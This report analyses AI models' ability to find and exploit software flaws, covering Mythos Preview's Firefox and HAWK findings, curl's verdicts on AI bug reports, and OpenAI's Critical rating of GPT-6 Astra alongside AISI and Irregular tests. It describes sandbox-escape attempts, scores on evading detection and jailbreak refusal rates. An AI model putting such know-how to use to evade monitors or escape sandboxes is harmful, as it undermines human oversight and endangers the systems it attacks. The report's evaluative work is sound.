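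Anthropic pointed out that 271 was more than ten times the number of flaws Mozilla had found with Opus 4.6. Mozilla credits both the stronger models and its own improved techniques. After the first round, it built its own software for running searches for flaws, and this found many unknown ones even with Opus 4.6.

People still did much of the work. The model looked for bugs and wrote test cases to prove they existed, but Mozilla's staff chose which parts of the code to search, removed duplicates, and checked and released the fixes. More than 100 people contributed code.

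A high rating from Mozilla also doesn't mean that anyone has exploited the bug. Mozilla bases the rating on how the program crashes and assumes that an attacker could exploit any such crash with enough effort. It rarely builds exploits to test this, because it prefers to spend the time finding and fixing more bugs. A single high-severity bug usually isn't enough to compromise Firefox, because the browser has several layers of protection.

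Mozilla also reported a failure by the model, which companies seldom do. Mozilla saw in its logs that the model had tried many times to escape the browser's sandbox by a route that human researchers had used in the past. Every attempt failed because Mozilla had since changed the browser's design to close that route. Hardening a program can therefore stop some attacks by a model that finds hundreds of bugs in it.

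### OpenSSL and HAWK

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts a large share of the world's internet traffic, and experts have examined its code for decades. On 27 January 2026 its maintainers published 12 vulnerabilities. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits researchers at the start-up AISLE with finding all 12, one of them jointly with someone from another company. OpenSSL rated one high severity, one moderate and ten low. The high-severity flaw could crash a program and might have let an attacker run code.

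AISLE had been searching OpenSSL with its AI system since August 2025, and says some of the problems dated back to 1998. Its researchers wrote or helped write five of the 12 fixes. AISLE also found six bugs that the maintainers fixed before the faulty code reached a release.

The AI's share of this work is harder to establish. AISLE says that AI discovered all 12 flaws and that its research team validated them. OpenSSL's record names only the people, so it confirms the flaws but not how the work was divided. AISLE's account doesn't name the models behind its system either, so the discoveries are hard to use as evidence for or against any developer's cyber rating. OpenSSL published these flaws before Anthropic's own staff began using Mythos Preview and before OpenAI first treated a model as High, so finding a serious flaw in well-tested software evidently didn't require either model.

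Different companies also sometimes report the same flaw, so adding up their totals would count some flaws twice. For example, VulnCheck noted that Anthropic reported an OpenSSL flaw well after AISLE had found it and provided a fix.

In HAWK, AI found a weakness in a mathematical design rather than a mistake in a program. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures and had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the scheme's key strength. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, which is strong outside confirmation of the finding. No one was using HAWK yet, so the discovery exposed no users and probably prevented later harm.

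### Google's Big Sleep

Big Sleep is an AI agent that Google DeepMind built with Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. Google's *A summer of security* says Big Sleep found its first real-world vulnerability in November 2024. The flaw was in SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine, and Google described it as exploitable.

In summer 2025, Google Cloud said Big Sleep had helped find a critical SQLite flaw known only to attackers, who were about to use it. Google's threat analysts had contributed intelligence about the attackers, so the AI was not working from the code alone. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reported that Google refused to explain how it had stopped the attack. A fix can confirm that the flaw existed, but not that an attack was imminent or how much the AI contributed.

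A month later Google listed 20 more flaws, in projects including the Redis database. According to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*, the agent had found and reproduced them without human help. Google had reported them to the maintainers, who had not yet fixed them, so Google's own account was the only evidence outsiders had at that point.

Google has since started using Big Sleep to check new Chrome code every day. Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* reported that Google's tools stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users in May 2026. Public counts usually omit such flaws because nobody issues a warning about code that was never released. The headline figure of 1,072 includes every bug Google fixed, even those that people reported, so it is a poor measure of what AI can find.

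### curl: from worthless reports to too many good ones

A small team maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with an estimated thirty billion installations. From 2019 the project paid people for reporting vulnerabilities. This bug bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, but founder Daniel Stenberg ended it in January 2026. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) and earlier posts that more than 15% of reports had once been genuine. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, largely because people were submitting plausible nonsense written by AI. The curl team still had to investigate each report, which took far longer than generating it.

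Stenberg had first tried asking people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. Bans failed because people opened new accounts. Stenberg found that comparable projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no significant rise in reports.

Careful use of AI was already producing better results. In October 2025 the curl team finished checking 809 possible problems from AISLE and another AI company, ZeroPath. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, reported that about 15% were real and that the team fixed them. That rate is similar to the bounty's in its best years, but it covers bugs of all kinds, not just vulnerabilities.

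The curl team has also published its verdicts on three later searches by or linked to leading AI developers:

| Date | Search | What it reported | Vulnerabilities curl accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | One scan with Mythos Preview | 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities | 1, low severity |
| June 2026 | A week's work by a Trail of Bits engineer in cooperation with OpenAI | 22 issues | 1 by 12 June |
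| November 2026 | Anthropic's scanning service | 45 vulnerabilities | 5, all low severity |

The June figures come from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, and he only presumed that the engineer had used OpenAI's models.

After the May scan, Stenberg (2026, *curl up 2026 summary* and related posts) called the hype around Mythos "primarily marketing", but added that AI tools in general were far better at finding flaws than any older code analyser. Curl also had more flaws than the one the scan found. The June release that fixed that flaw disclosed 18 vulnerabilities, six of which AISLE says it found. Mythos Preview had probably missed many of the 18, though the scan was only a first attempt and Stenberg didn't run it himself.

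The November results help explain why Anthropic's figures look so much better than a maintainer's. Both can agree that findings are real but report very different totals, because the maintainer may class most of them as ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 of the 45 findings (91%) were real problems, close to the 94% that Anthropic's outside reviewers judged valid across all projects. But curl considered 36 of the 41 ordinary bugs, leaving five vulnerabilities, or 11% of all the findings. Claude had rated all but one of the 45 as low severity, and curl had recently tightened its criteria for calling something a vulnerability, so the share would probably be higher for findings that Anthropic considers serious.

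According to Stenberg, worthless AI reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, and his problem now is the number of good ones. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as its bounty had produced in nearly seven years. The team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July to recover. Most of the flaws are minor, but in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the October release would fix a high-severity one, only the third since 2021. He did not say who had found it.

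### What discoveries show about a cyber rating

A confirmed flaw proves that a model could find it with the tools and human help it had. OpenAI's High and Critical levels also depend on whether the model can exploit flaws, and it may be able to exploit far fewer than it finds. In Anthropic's Firefox 147 test, for instance, nearly all the successful exploits relied on the same two flaws. The zero-days that OpenAI says Astra found would likewise be stronger evidence for a High or Critical rating if the model could also exploit them.

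Discoveries are also hard to turn into a success rate. Companies announce the flaws a model found, but they rarely say how much code it searched without finding any or what the search cost. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in a real program, so nobody can calculate what share the model missed. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge could calculate that share only for the flaws its organisers had planted, not for the real flaws the finalists also found.

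Anthropic's running totals are also limited as evidence for a rating because they combine all Claude models, while a rating applies to one. They can't show whether Mythos Preview crossed a threshold that Opus 4.6 had not. Mozilla's figures come closer to showing this, but they also reflect improvements in Mozilla's tools.

More searching can also make models seem more capable. Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities published by 21 major organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Better models probably caused some of that rise, but Anthropic's credits for its Glasswing partners had also paid for much more searching.

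Defenders were the first to find most of the flaws in these counts. RUSI's commentary cites earlier research in which zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after someone privately discovered the flaw. If maintainers use AI to find and fix old flaws sooner, attackers should lose many of those exploits. But in the short run, attackers with similar models can search the same code, and more than 4,400 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers were still unpatched in November.

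This backlog matters more for Google's cyber level than for OpenAI's. Google rates expected harm, which depends partly on whether maintainers can write patches as fast as models find bugs. OpenAI counts a model's skill at finding flaws towards its High level even if only defenders use that skill.

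## GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated "Critical"

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a Critical cyber rating, its first for any model. Two days later it began releasing the model to the public, with the most advanced hacking abilities restricted. OpenAI's best evidence came from two trials in which Astra built working attacks on a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system without expert guidance. Irregular, the hired evaluator, found a large improvement over the previous model but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In December, AISI reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every run they completed.

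### From "cannot rule out" to Critical in 25 days

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of testing. It had rated earlier models High at most, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it compared with Astra.

OpenAI tightened security and paused some of its work on Astra, but kept developing the model. It had already paused some training for two weeks after AI agents taking a hacking test compromised Hugging Face systems, though Astra was not involved. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run.

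On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold and that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. Because OpenAI gave the rating only when it considered the safeguards ready, it never had to impose the full halt that its framework otherwise requires at Critical. To its credit, it had started strengthening those safeguards in August, before it was sure Astra needed them. But outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's judgment that they are adequate, because it publishes only a summary of its internal report on them.

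OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that the model meets the Critical threshold for hacking. This makes the September rating different from the company's first High ratings in February and March, which were precautionary. OpenAI still uses precautionary ratings, and treats Astra as High for biological and chemical risks on that basis.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) restates the threshold more plainly, saying that Astra can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This is a little looser than the framework, which requires exploits "of all severity levels" and "without human intervention". A model that occasionally needed a person's help would fit the overview's description but not the framework's definition.

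OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and developers over the following days. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Other customers got a model trained to refuse such work. When OpenAI tested the models with prompts designed to get round their refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also runs separate filters that can catch requests the model fails to refuse. The Critical rating describes what Astra can do, but with these safeguards most customers should be able to get much less from it.

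### New tests without pass marks

OpenAI dropped most of the tests it had used to decide whether a model was High. It retired its capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges and CVE-Bench because they were saturated. It also retired VulnLMP, the search for flaws in hardened software that had helped keep GPT-5.5 below Critical. Its list of tests for Astra also omits its own cyber range. Readers therefore can't use scores on any of these tests to compare OpenAI's first High model with its first Critical one.

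In their place, OpenAI used four public benchmarks and two tests of its own. In one of the public benchmarks, SRE-Bench, a model has to work out how 262 compiled programs behave without seeing their source code. With four attempts at each, Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. This is a big improvement, but the test was new to OpenAI's system cards and Astra's score was already close to the maximum.

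Another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, tests whether models can find 183 known flaws in two browsers' JavaScript engines. OpenAI decided that the public grading program didn't reliably identify whether a model had found the right flaw, so it had an AI agent check the answers instead. That may be more accurate, but it makes OpenAI's scores harder to compare with anyone else's.

OpenAI's own Sandbox Bench is harder, with 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally. Nearly all of the flaws involved are zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on this software alone, because other layers of protection surround it. The result is still relevant to the rating because one of the framework's examples of a Critical threat is an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

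OpenAI doesn't say what score on any of these tests would indicate Critical ability, so an outsider can't tell what results would have left Astra at High. Its first High ratings depended on "canary thresholds", scores that a model had to reach on each test. In the biology chapter of Astra's system card, OpenAI gives a pass mark for every current test, such as 54% on one about laboratory protocols. For the cyber rating, OpenAI seems to have relied mainly on its experts' judgment, which its framework allows.

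### The perfect score on ExploitBench

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test based on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 78% in June.

A score of 100% doesn't mean that every attempt succeeded. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and awarded full credit if any of them ended with the model running its own code. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt at every flaw, and the attempts are independent, then:

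chance of a perfect score = (1 − (1 − p)⁵)⁴¹

A model that succeeded on only 60% of its attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of scoring 100%. Astra was probably more reliable than that, because it scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

The more serious problem is contamination, meaning that a model has seen a test's answers, or material close to them, during training. OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated the score. In one task it cites, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then ran its code using a different flaw that it recalled and that had been public since 2024. An attacker could do the same against an old version of a browser, but not against a version that fixes the recalled flaw.

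OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did and used far less text. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits. These are better evidence of skill than the perfect score, because Astra can't have remembered them from published reports.

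OpenAI shows the scores on the new version in a chart but doesn't give the figures in its text. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, Astra scored 39.0%. The commentary treats the gap between 100% and 39% as a measure of how much the older score overstated Astra's ability.

That is probably too simple, because the two percentages may not measure the same thing. The 100% is a best-of-five score, and the older test also gives partial credit. With 20 new flaws, the share that a model exploits at least once can only be a multiple of 5%, so 39% must be some kind of average, such as 39 successes in 100 attempts, with five attempts at each flaw. If that is right, Astra's best-of-five score on the new flaws could be roughly 39% to 92%, depending on whether it kept succeeding on the same flaws or had a similar chance with all of them. The new flaws may also be harder than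 the old ones.

The commentary also reports that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which is harder to pass by luck or memory. The benchmark gives no partial credit and counts a success only if the model used the intended flaw. In the spring, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in about 17% of tasks, with a limit of two hours per task. The two scores aren't comparable because OpenAI used a later version of the benchmark, with 869 tasks, and limited how much text the model could write instead of how long it could take.

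None of these benchmarks could establish a Critical rating by itself. ExploitBench and ExploitGym mostly start from a flaw that someone else has already found, while the Critical threshold requires zero-days. V8 is also only part of a browser, and a real attacker would still have to get past the browser's other defences.

### Trials on a real browser and operating system

OpenAI tested for zero-days more directly by having Astra attack widely used, hardened software in a laboratory. The targets included a browser and an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls everything else on the machine. OpenAI hasn't named either product because the flaws might not have been fixed everywhere.

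Astra received a goal, the target's source code, common research tools and web access, and it could run up to 64 helper agents at a time. OpenAI's experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but the rules prohibited them from suggesting ideas or steering the research. This restriction matters because a human researcher normally tells an AI model where to look and stops it from wasting time on dead ends.

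In the browser trial, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and, after 29 hours, had an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating-system trial, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine in no more than 12 hours.

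GPT-5.5 had never produced a complete exploit in VulnLMP, and OpenAI had cited that as a reason not to rate it Critical. Counting Astra's success towards a Critical rating was therefore consistent.

The experts intervened once in the browser trial, when they noticed that the target was missing protections and replaced it with a harder one. This gave Astra no information about how to break in, so it barely weakens the claim that the model worked alone. It does show that even specialists can easily set up a "hardened" target that is weaker than they intended.

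OpenAI chose the targets, ran the trials and judged the results, and outsiders can't repeat them. OpenAI's two accounts also differ slightly. On 1 September, it said Astra had combined several flaws to take over the operating system, but in the system card it said the model found several and used one. The outcome is the same either way, but outsiders have no record to check which account is right. The software's maintainers could eventually confirm the flaws, as Mozilla did for Mythos Preview, but this would help readers only if someone linked the fixes to Astra.

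OpenAI also doesn't say whether Astra failed against any other hardened targets. The two successes prove that Astra has the ability, but without the number of failures, nobody can tell how widely it applies.

### What Irregular found

Irregular tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a suite of 226 challenges on current software and hardware. Each challenge gives the model a goal, such as reading protected data, without a deliberately planted flaw or a planned route to the goal. Some challenges require finding a previously unknown flaw (a zero-day), and others can be solved with a known flaw in a realistic set-up. Astra solved 86 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

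| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Irregular predicted how difficult each challenge would be, but its predictions don't match the results very well. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three difficulty levels. Irregular's experts may be judging difficulty by features that don't make a challenge harder for a model.

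Astra's failure on all seven Elite challenges is therefore difficult to interpret. With so few challenges, a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. Astra probably solves Elite challenges less often than Hard ones, but the result doesn't show that it can never solve them.

Astra found and exploited zero-days in a widely used database system, a browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile phone. These flaws gave an attacker very different amounts of power. The database flaw could let an attacker run commands on the server. The phone flaw only let an app that could already read text messages change or delete them. Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, so the browser attack would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer. OpenAI's summary of Irregular's work mentions zero-days "affecting browsers" but omits that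 the sandbox was disabled.

Astra also did better at longer attacks, with an average success rate of 59% on Irregular's ten multi-stage scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved nine of them at least once. Irregular estimated that each solution cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token for both models.

But Astra was only about as good at avoiding detection as earlier OpenAI models. It scored 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 53% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025. Irregular may have changed some of the challenges since then, but there is no sign that OpenAI's models became much better at avoiding detection during a year in which they became far better at breaking into systems.

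Irregular concluded that Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". It also said that the abilities it had observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

### "Many hardened real-world critical systems"

Irregular's last finding seems to contradict the rating. The first of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical requires a model to be able to develop zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular, the only outside tester whose hacking results OpenAI published with the rating, saw no success against fully hardened systems.

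Both statements could be true, partly because "hardened" and "fully hardened" may describe different levels of protection. Neither company defines its term precisely. A system with its normal protections switched on would be hardened in OpenAI's sense, but it could still lack the extra restrictions that a careful administrator would add. Astra might be able to break into that system but not into one with the extra restrictions.

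OpenAI and Irregular also gave Astra different resources. OpenAI let it use the web, run dozens of helper agents and spend 41 hours on one browser. Irregular kept its tests off the public internet and had 226 challenges to get through. With more time and help, Astra might have succeeded on some of the targets where it failed. OpenAI treats its own evaluations as a lower bound for this reason, and the same applies to Irregular's.

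Even so, the word "many" was hard to justify from the published evidence. OpenAI described success against two hardened products. Irregular tested many more systems, but its results add no further examples if none of the systems Astra broke into was fully hardened. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or may have reasoned that a model able to break into a modern browser and an operating system could probably break into many other products. That inference is plausible because browsers and operating systems are among the most carefully defended programs that most people use.

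"Critical systems" is also open to interpretation. Hospitals, banks and power companies depend on browsers and operating systems, so a flaw in that software could be very damaging. But the framework's examples of a Critical threat involve military and industrial systems, and OpenAI's published tests of Astra didn't include an attack on either.

In early September, the public evidence easily justified a precautionary Critical rating. OpenAI's stronger claim, that Astra meets the threshold, depended heavily on two trials that outsiders couldn't check.

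### Zero Energy, a network with no planted way in

A model meets the second definition of Critical if it can carry out whole attacks on hardened targets using new strategies. OpenAI's own tests of Astra provided little evidence about this ability, but AISI tested a similar one.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes results from Zero Energy, a new cyber range that simulates a company's network. In AISI's earlier ranges, such as "The Last Ones", the designers planted a chain of weaknesses for the model to find. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route, so the designers couldn't be certain that a way in existed.

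AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's NCSC reviewed the design. In its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI calls the network "threat-modelled", meaning that its designers planned the defences around how attackers might approach it.

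| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

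AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI saw the models form hypotheses, test them with experiments, and build or repair their own tools, rather than only try known tools one after another. It had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's average cost was close to its median, all 12 successful attacks cost about $2,000 in total. A criminal group could easily afford that, but it would also need a version of the model without safeguards.

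### What 12 out of 12 shows

Twelve successes in 12 runs don't prove that the model always succeeds. If its true success rate is p, and the runs are independent, the chance that all 12 succeed is p¹². To find the lowest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, we can set this chance to 5%:

p¹² = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

A model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so we can say with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this network is above about 78%. This is a one-sided limit. The two-sided method used for the earlier ranges for "The Last Ones" is slightly stricter and would put the lower limit at about 74%.

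For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, the one-sided limit is about 76%. The runs are therefore no evidence that the newer model is more reliable than GPT-6 Astra on this range. The newer model was much faster, though, with a median time just over a third of GPT-6 Astra's.

The 78% applies only to Zero Energy. AISI ran the models against the same network each time, so the result doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into 78% of companies with similar protection. A model could exploit one weakness in this network every time and still fail against most other networks. Irregular's 226 challenges are a better guide to how Astra performs across different targets, and it failed most of them.

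### A head start and no defenders

A setup error also gave the model a head start on Zero Energy, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The result therefore doesn't prove that the model could have broken into the network as AISI designed it.

The configuration error weakens the claim that the network was properly hardened. It doesn't make the test unrealistic, because real companies also make such mistakes and attackers look for them. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had the head start, it can't have been enough on its own, because that model never succeeded.

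No security team was watching the network either. In a real company, someone might notice an intruder during an attack that typically lasts 15 hours, and could disconnect machines or reset passwords. The lack of a security team matters more because Irregular found that Astra was no better than its predecessor at avoiding detection. AISI's results show that the network's built-in protections didn't stop the models, but not whether a competent security team would have.

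AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. Its results therefore don't show what a member of the public could do with either model. They are more relevant to what someone could do after stealing the model or finding a reliable way round its safeguards, and to OpenAI's own use of versions that refuse less.

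### AISI's support for the rating

Despite these limits, AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold, as Constantin reported. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it released the model in November.

AISI's opinion carries weight because AISI designed the test and doesn't depend on OpenAI for money, although it needs OpenAI's cooperation to get versions without safeguards. AISI also filled a gap in OpenAI's evidence by showing that Astra could plan and complete a long attack on a whole network. OpenAI had only shown that Astra could find and exploit flaws in individual products. Under the framework, either ability could be enough for a Critical rating.

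Zero Energy fits most of the second definition. The models worked without human help and found routes that nobody had planned. It is less clear whether their strategies were "novel", because a route can be new to the people who built a network and still consist of familiar techniques, as most real intrusions do. The biggest doubt is still whether a network with a setup error and no defenders counts as a "hardened target".

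The rating was therefore much better supported in December than when OpenAI gave it three months earlier. If OpenAI had waited for AISI's results, it would have released Astra either much later or with a rating that was probably too low. A company that rates a model before release will often have to act before the best outside evidence exists.

The NCSC published a response on the same day that AISI published its results. It called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet. The response shows that the government's cybersecurity specialists took the test seriously as a guide to real risk, but it doesn't independently confirm the rating, because the NCSC was responding to AISI's results and had reviewed the range's design.

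AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models. Astra is the only model family that its developer has rated Critical under OpenAI's definition, but Anthropic and Google don't use that definition, and their best models might do just as well on the range.

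## Open-weight models and smaller developers

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can't monitor users, ban those who misuse the model or withdraw it, and anyone can remove its refusals. This makes it hard to correct a mistake in judging the model's hacking ability. In 2026 the developer Reflection rated its open-weight model Beam, and Amazon rated its closed model Nova 2.0 Lite, each company using its own definition of "critical". The Chinese company Z.ai published hacking scores for a stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.3, but no rating. Outside testers put the best open-weight models roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

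### Amazon's rating of Nova 2.0 Lite

A model crosses Amazon's critical cyber threshold if it helps a non-expert find valuable vulnerabilities and attack them in ways that go beyond what public tools and research already allow. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) concluded that Nova 2.0 Lite did not cross that threshold.

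The model scored above 85% on general security quizzes. On Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking puzzles, it did 7.5% better than the older Nova 1.0 Pro, which probably means it solved three more puzzles. Most of the gain was on easy puzzles, and the model had guidance. On harder puzzles, it often found the flaw but failed to build a working exploit. Amazon's testers then tried the model on Hack The Box, a platform with realistic practice networks, first alone, then with extra context, and finally as an assistant to a person. They saw only a marginal improvement, in cloud security.

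Amazon's threshold depends on what people can do with the model, so the natural test would compare novices who have it with novices who have only public tools. Amazon commissioned a study of nearly 800 participants for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it gives no number of participants for hacking. It names outside auditors only for the other two risk areas. Amazon's verdict is still easy to believe, because a model that struggles to write exploits for puzzles is unlikely to turn a novice into a capable attacker.

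### Reflection's rating of Beam

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) rates Beam "Limited" for cyber offence. Reflection defines a Limited model as one that doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, or expand the threat compared with "comparable open-weight models". A Critical model makes a decisive contribution either to a severe attack on critical infrastructure or to a broad weakening of defences. That contribution must also have been impossible with an already released open model or a leading model that lacks robust safeguards.

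Reflection ran Beam on 50 private capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from Irregular, allowing up to 1,000 commands for each. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the single expert one. It solved the second-highest number of the 14 hard challenges, though no model solved more than six. These results imply that Beam solved a total in the low twenties, while the two best models in the comparison solved 31.

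The pattern is strange because most of the other models solved all or nearly all the easy challenges. Reflection's software for running the model wasn't tuned for hacking, and the company acknowledges that better software could raise the scores materially.

Irregular also tested Beam itself. The model's average success rate was 43% to 60%, depending on the type of task, and it completed none of the long scenarios. A year earlier, Irregular had measured 37% to 43% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 53% to 100% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, both of which OpenAI kept below High. Irregular may have changed its challenges since then, but the figures suggest that Beam wouldn't be near OpenAI's Critical level either. Irregular concluded that Beam "in its tested form" did not materially alter the threat, but other people can retrain the model.

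### Three meanings of "critical"

The two verdicts can't be lined up with OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra, because the companies are asking different questions:

| | Amazon | Reflection | OpenAI (first route to Critical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries out the attack | A non-expert helped by the model | Not specified | The model, without human intervention |
| What the attack achieves | Exploits high-value vulnerabilities | Severe harm to infrastructure, or weaker defences generally | Zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems |
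| Compared with | Existing public tools and research | Released open models and poorly safeguarded leading ones | Nothing; the standard is fixed |
| Verdict | Nova 2.0 Lite: not crossed | Beam: Limited | GPT-6 Astra: Critical |

A model that guided a novice through an attack on one valuable but badly protected program might cross Amazon's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's. If someone had already released an open-weight model as good at hacking as Astra, a second, equally capable one could still meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, but Reflection could rate it Limited because it added nothing new.

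The evidence doesn't match either. Reflection acknowledges that its 50 CTF challenges don't test attacks on hardened real-world targets, which OpenAI's definition requires.

### What Z.ai and Moonshot disclosed

Z.ai published no cyber results for GLM-5.2, which it released in June 2026. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and the model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives scores on three hacking benchmarks but doesn't assign a risk level. The card says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as training grew. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise, so the improvement was at least partly intended.

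The choice of benchmark changes the picture a great deal:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws in Chrome's engine) | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved out of 869, two-hour limit) | 105 | 181 | 216 |

All eight models in Z.ai's comparison scored between 77% and 85% on CyberGym, so GLM-5.3's narrow lead means little. On exploitation, GLM-5.3 scored well below the two closed models but more than twice as high as GLM-5.2.

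Z.ai delayed the weights by two weeks so that selected security partners could test the model first. Like Anthropic with Mythos Preview, it acted on a judgment about danger, but without a published threshold that anyone could check. Two weeks gives defenders very little time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models this capable would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a competing product, and the earlier GLM-5.2 had already helped defenders. Hugging Face used it to investigate the breach involving OpenAI's models after American models' safeguards got in the way.

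Moonshot, another Chinese developer, reduced the offensive hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's October report, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) added that the company had cut hacking data. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) found Moonshot's account of this unusually frank for a launch post, but noted that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out.

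This is a sensible precaution for an open-weight model, because teaching a model an ability it never learned is harder than removing its refusals. But readers still need a rating of how much ability is left.

### What government testers found

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks.

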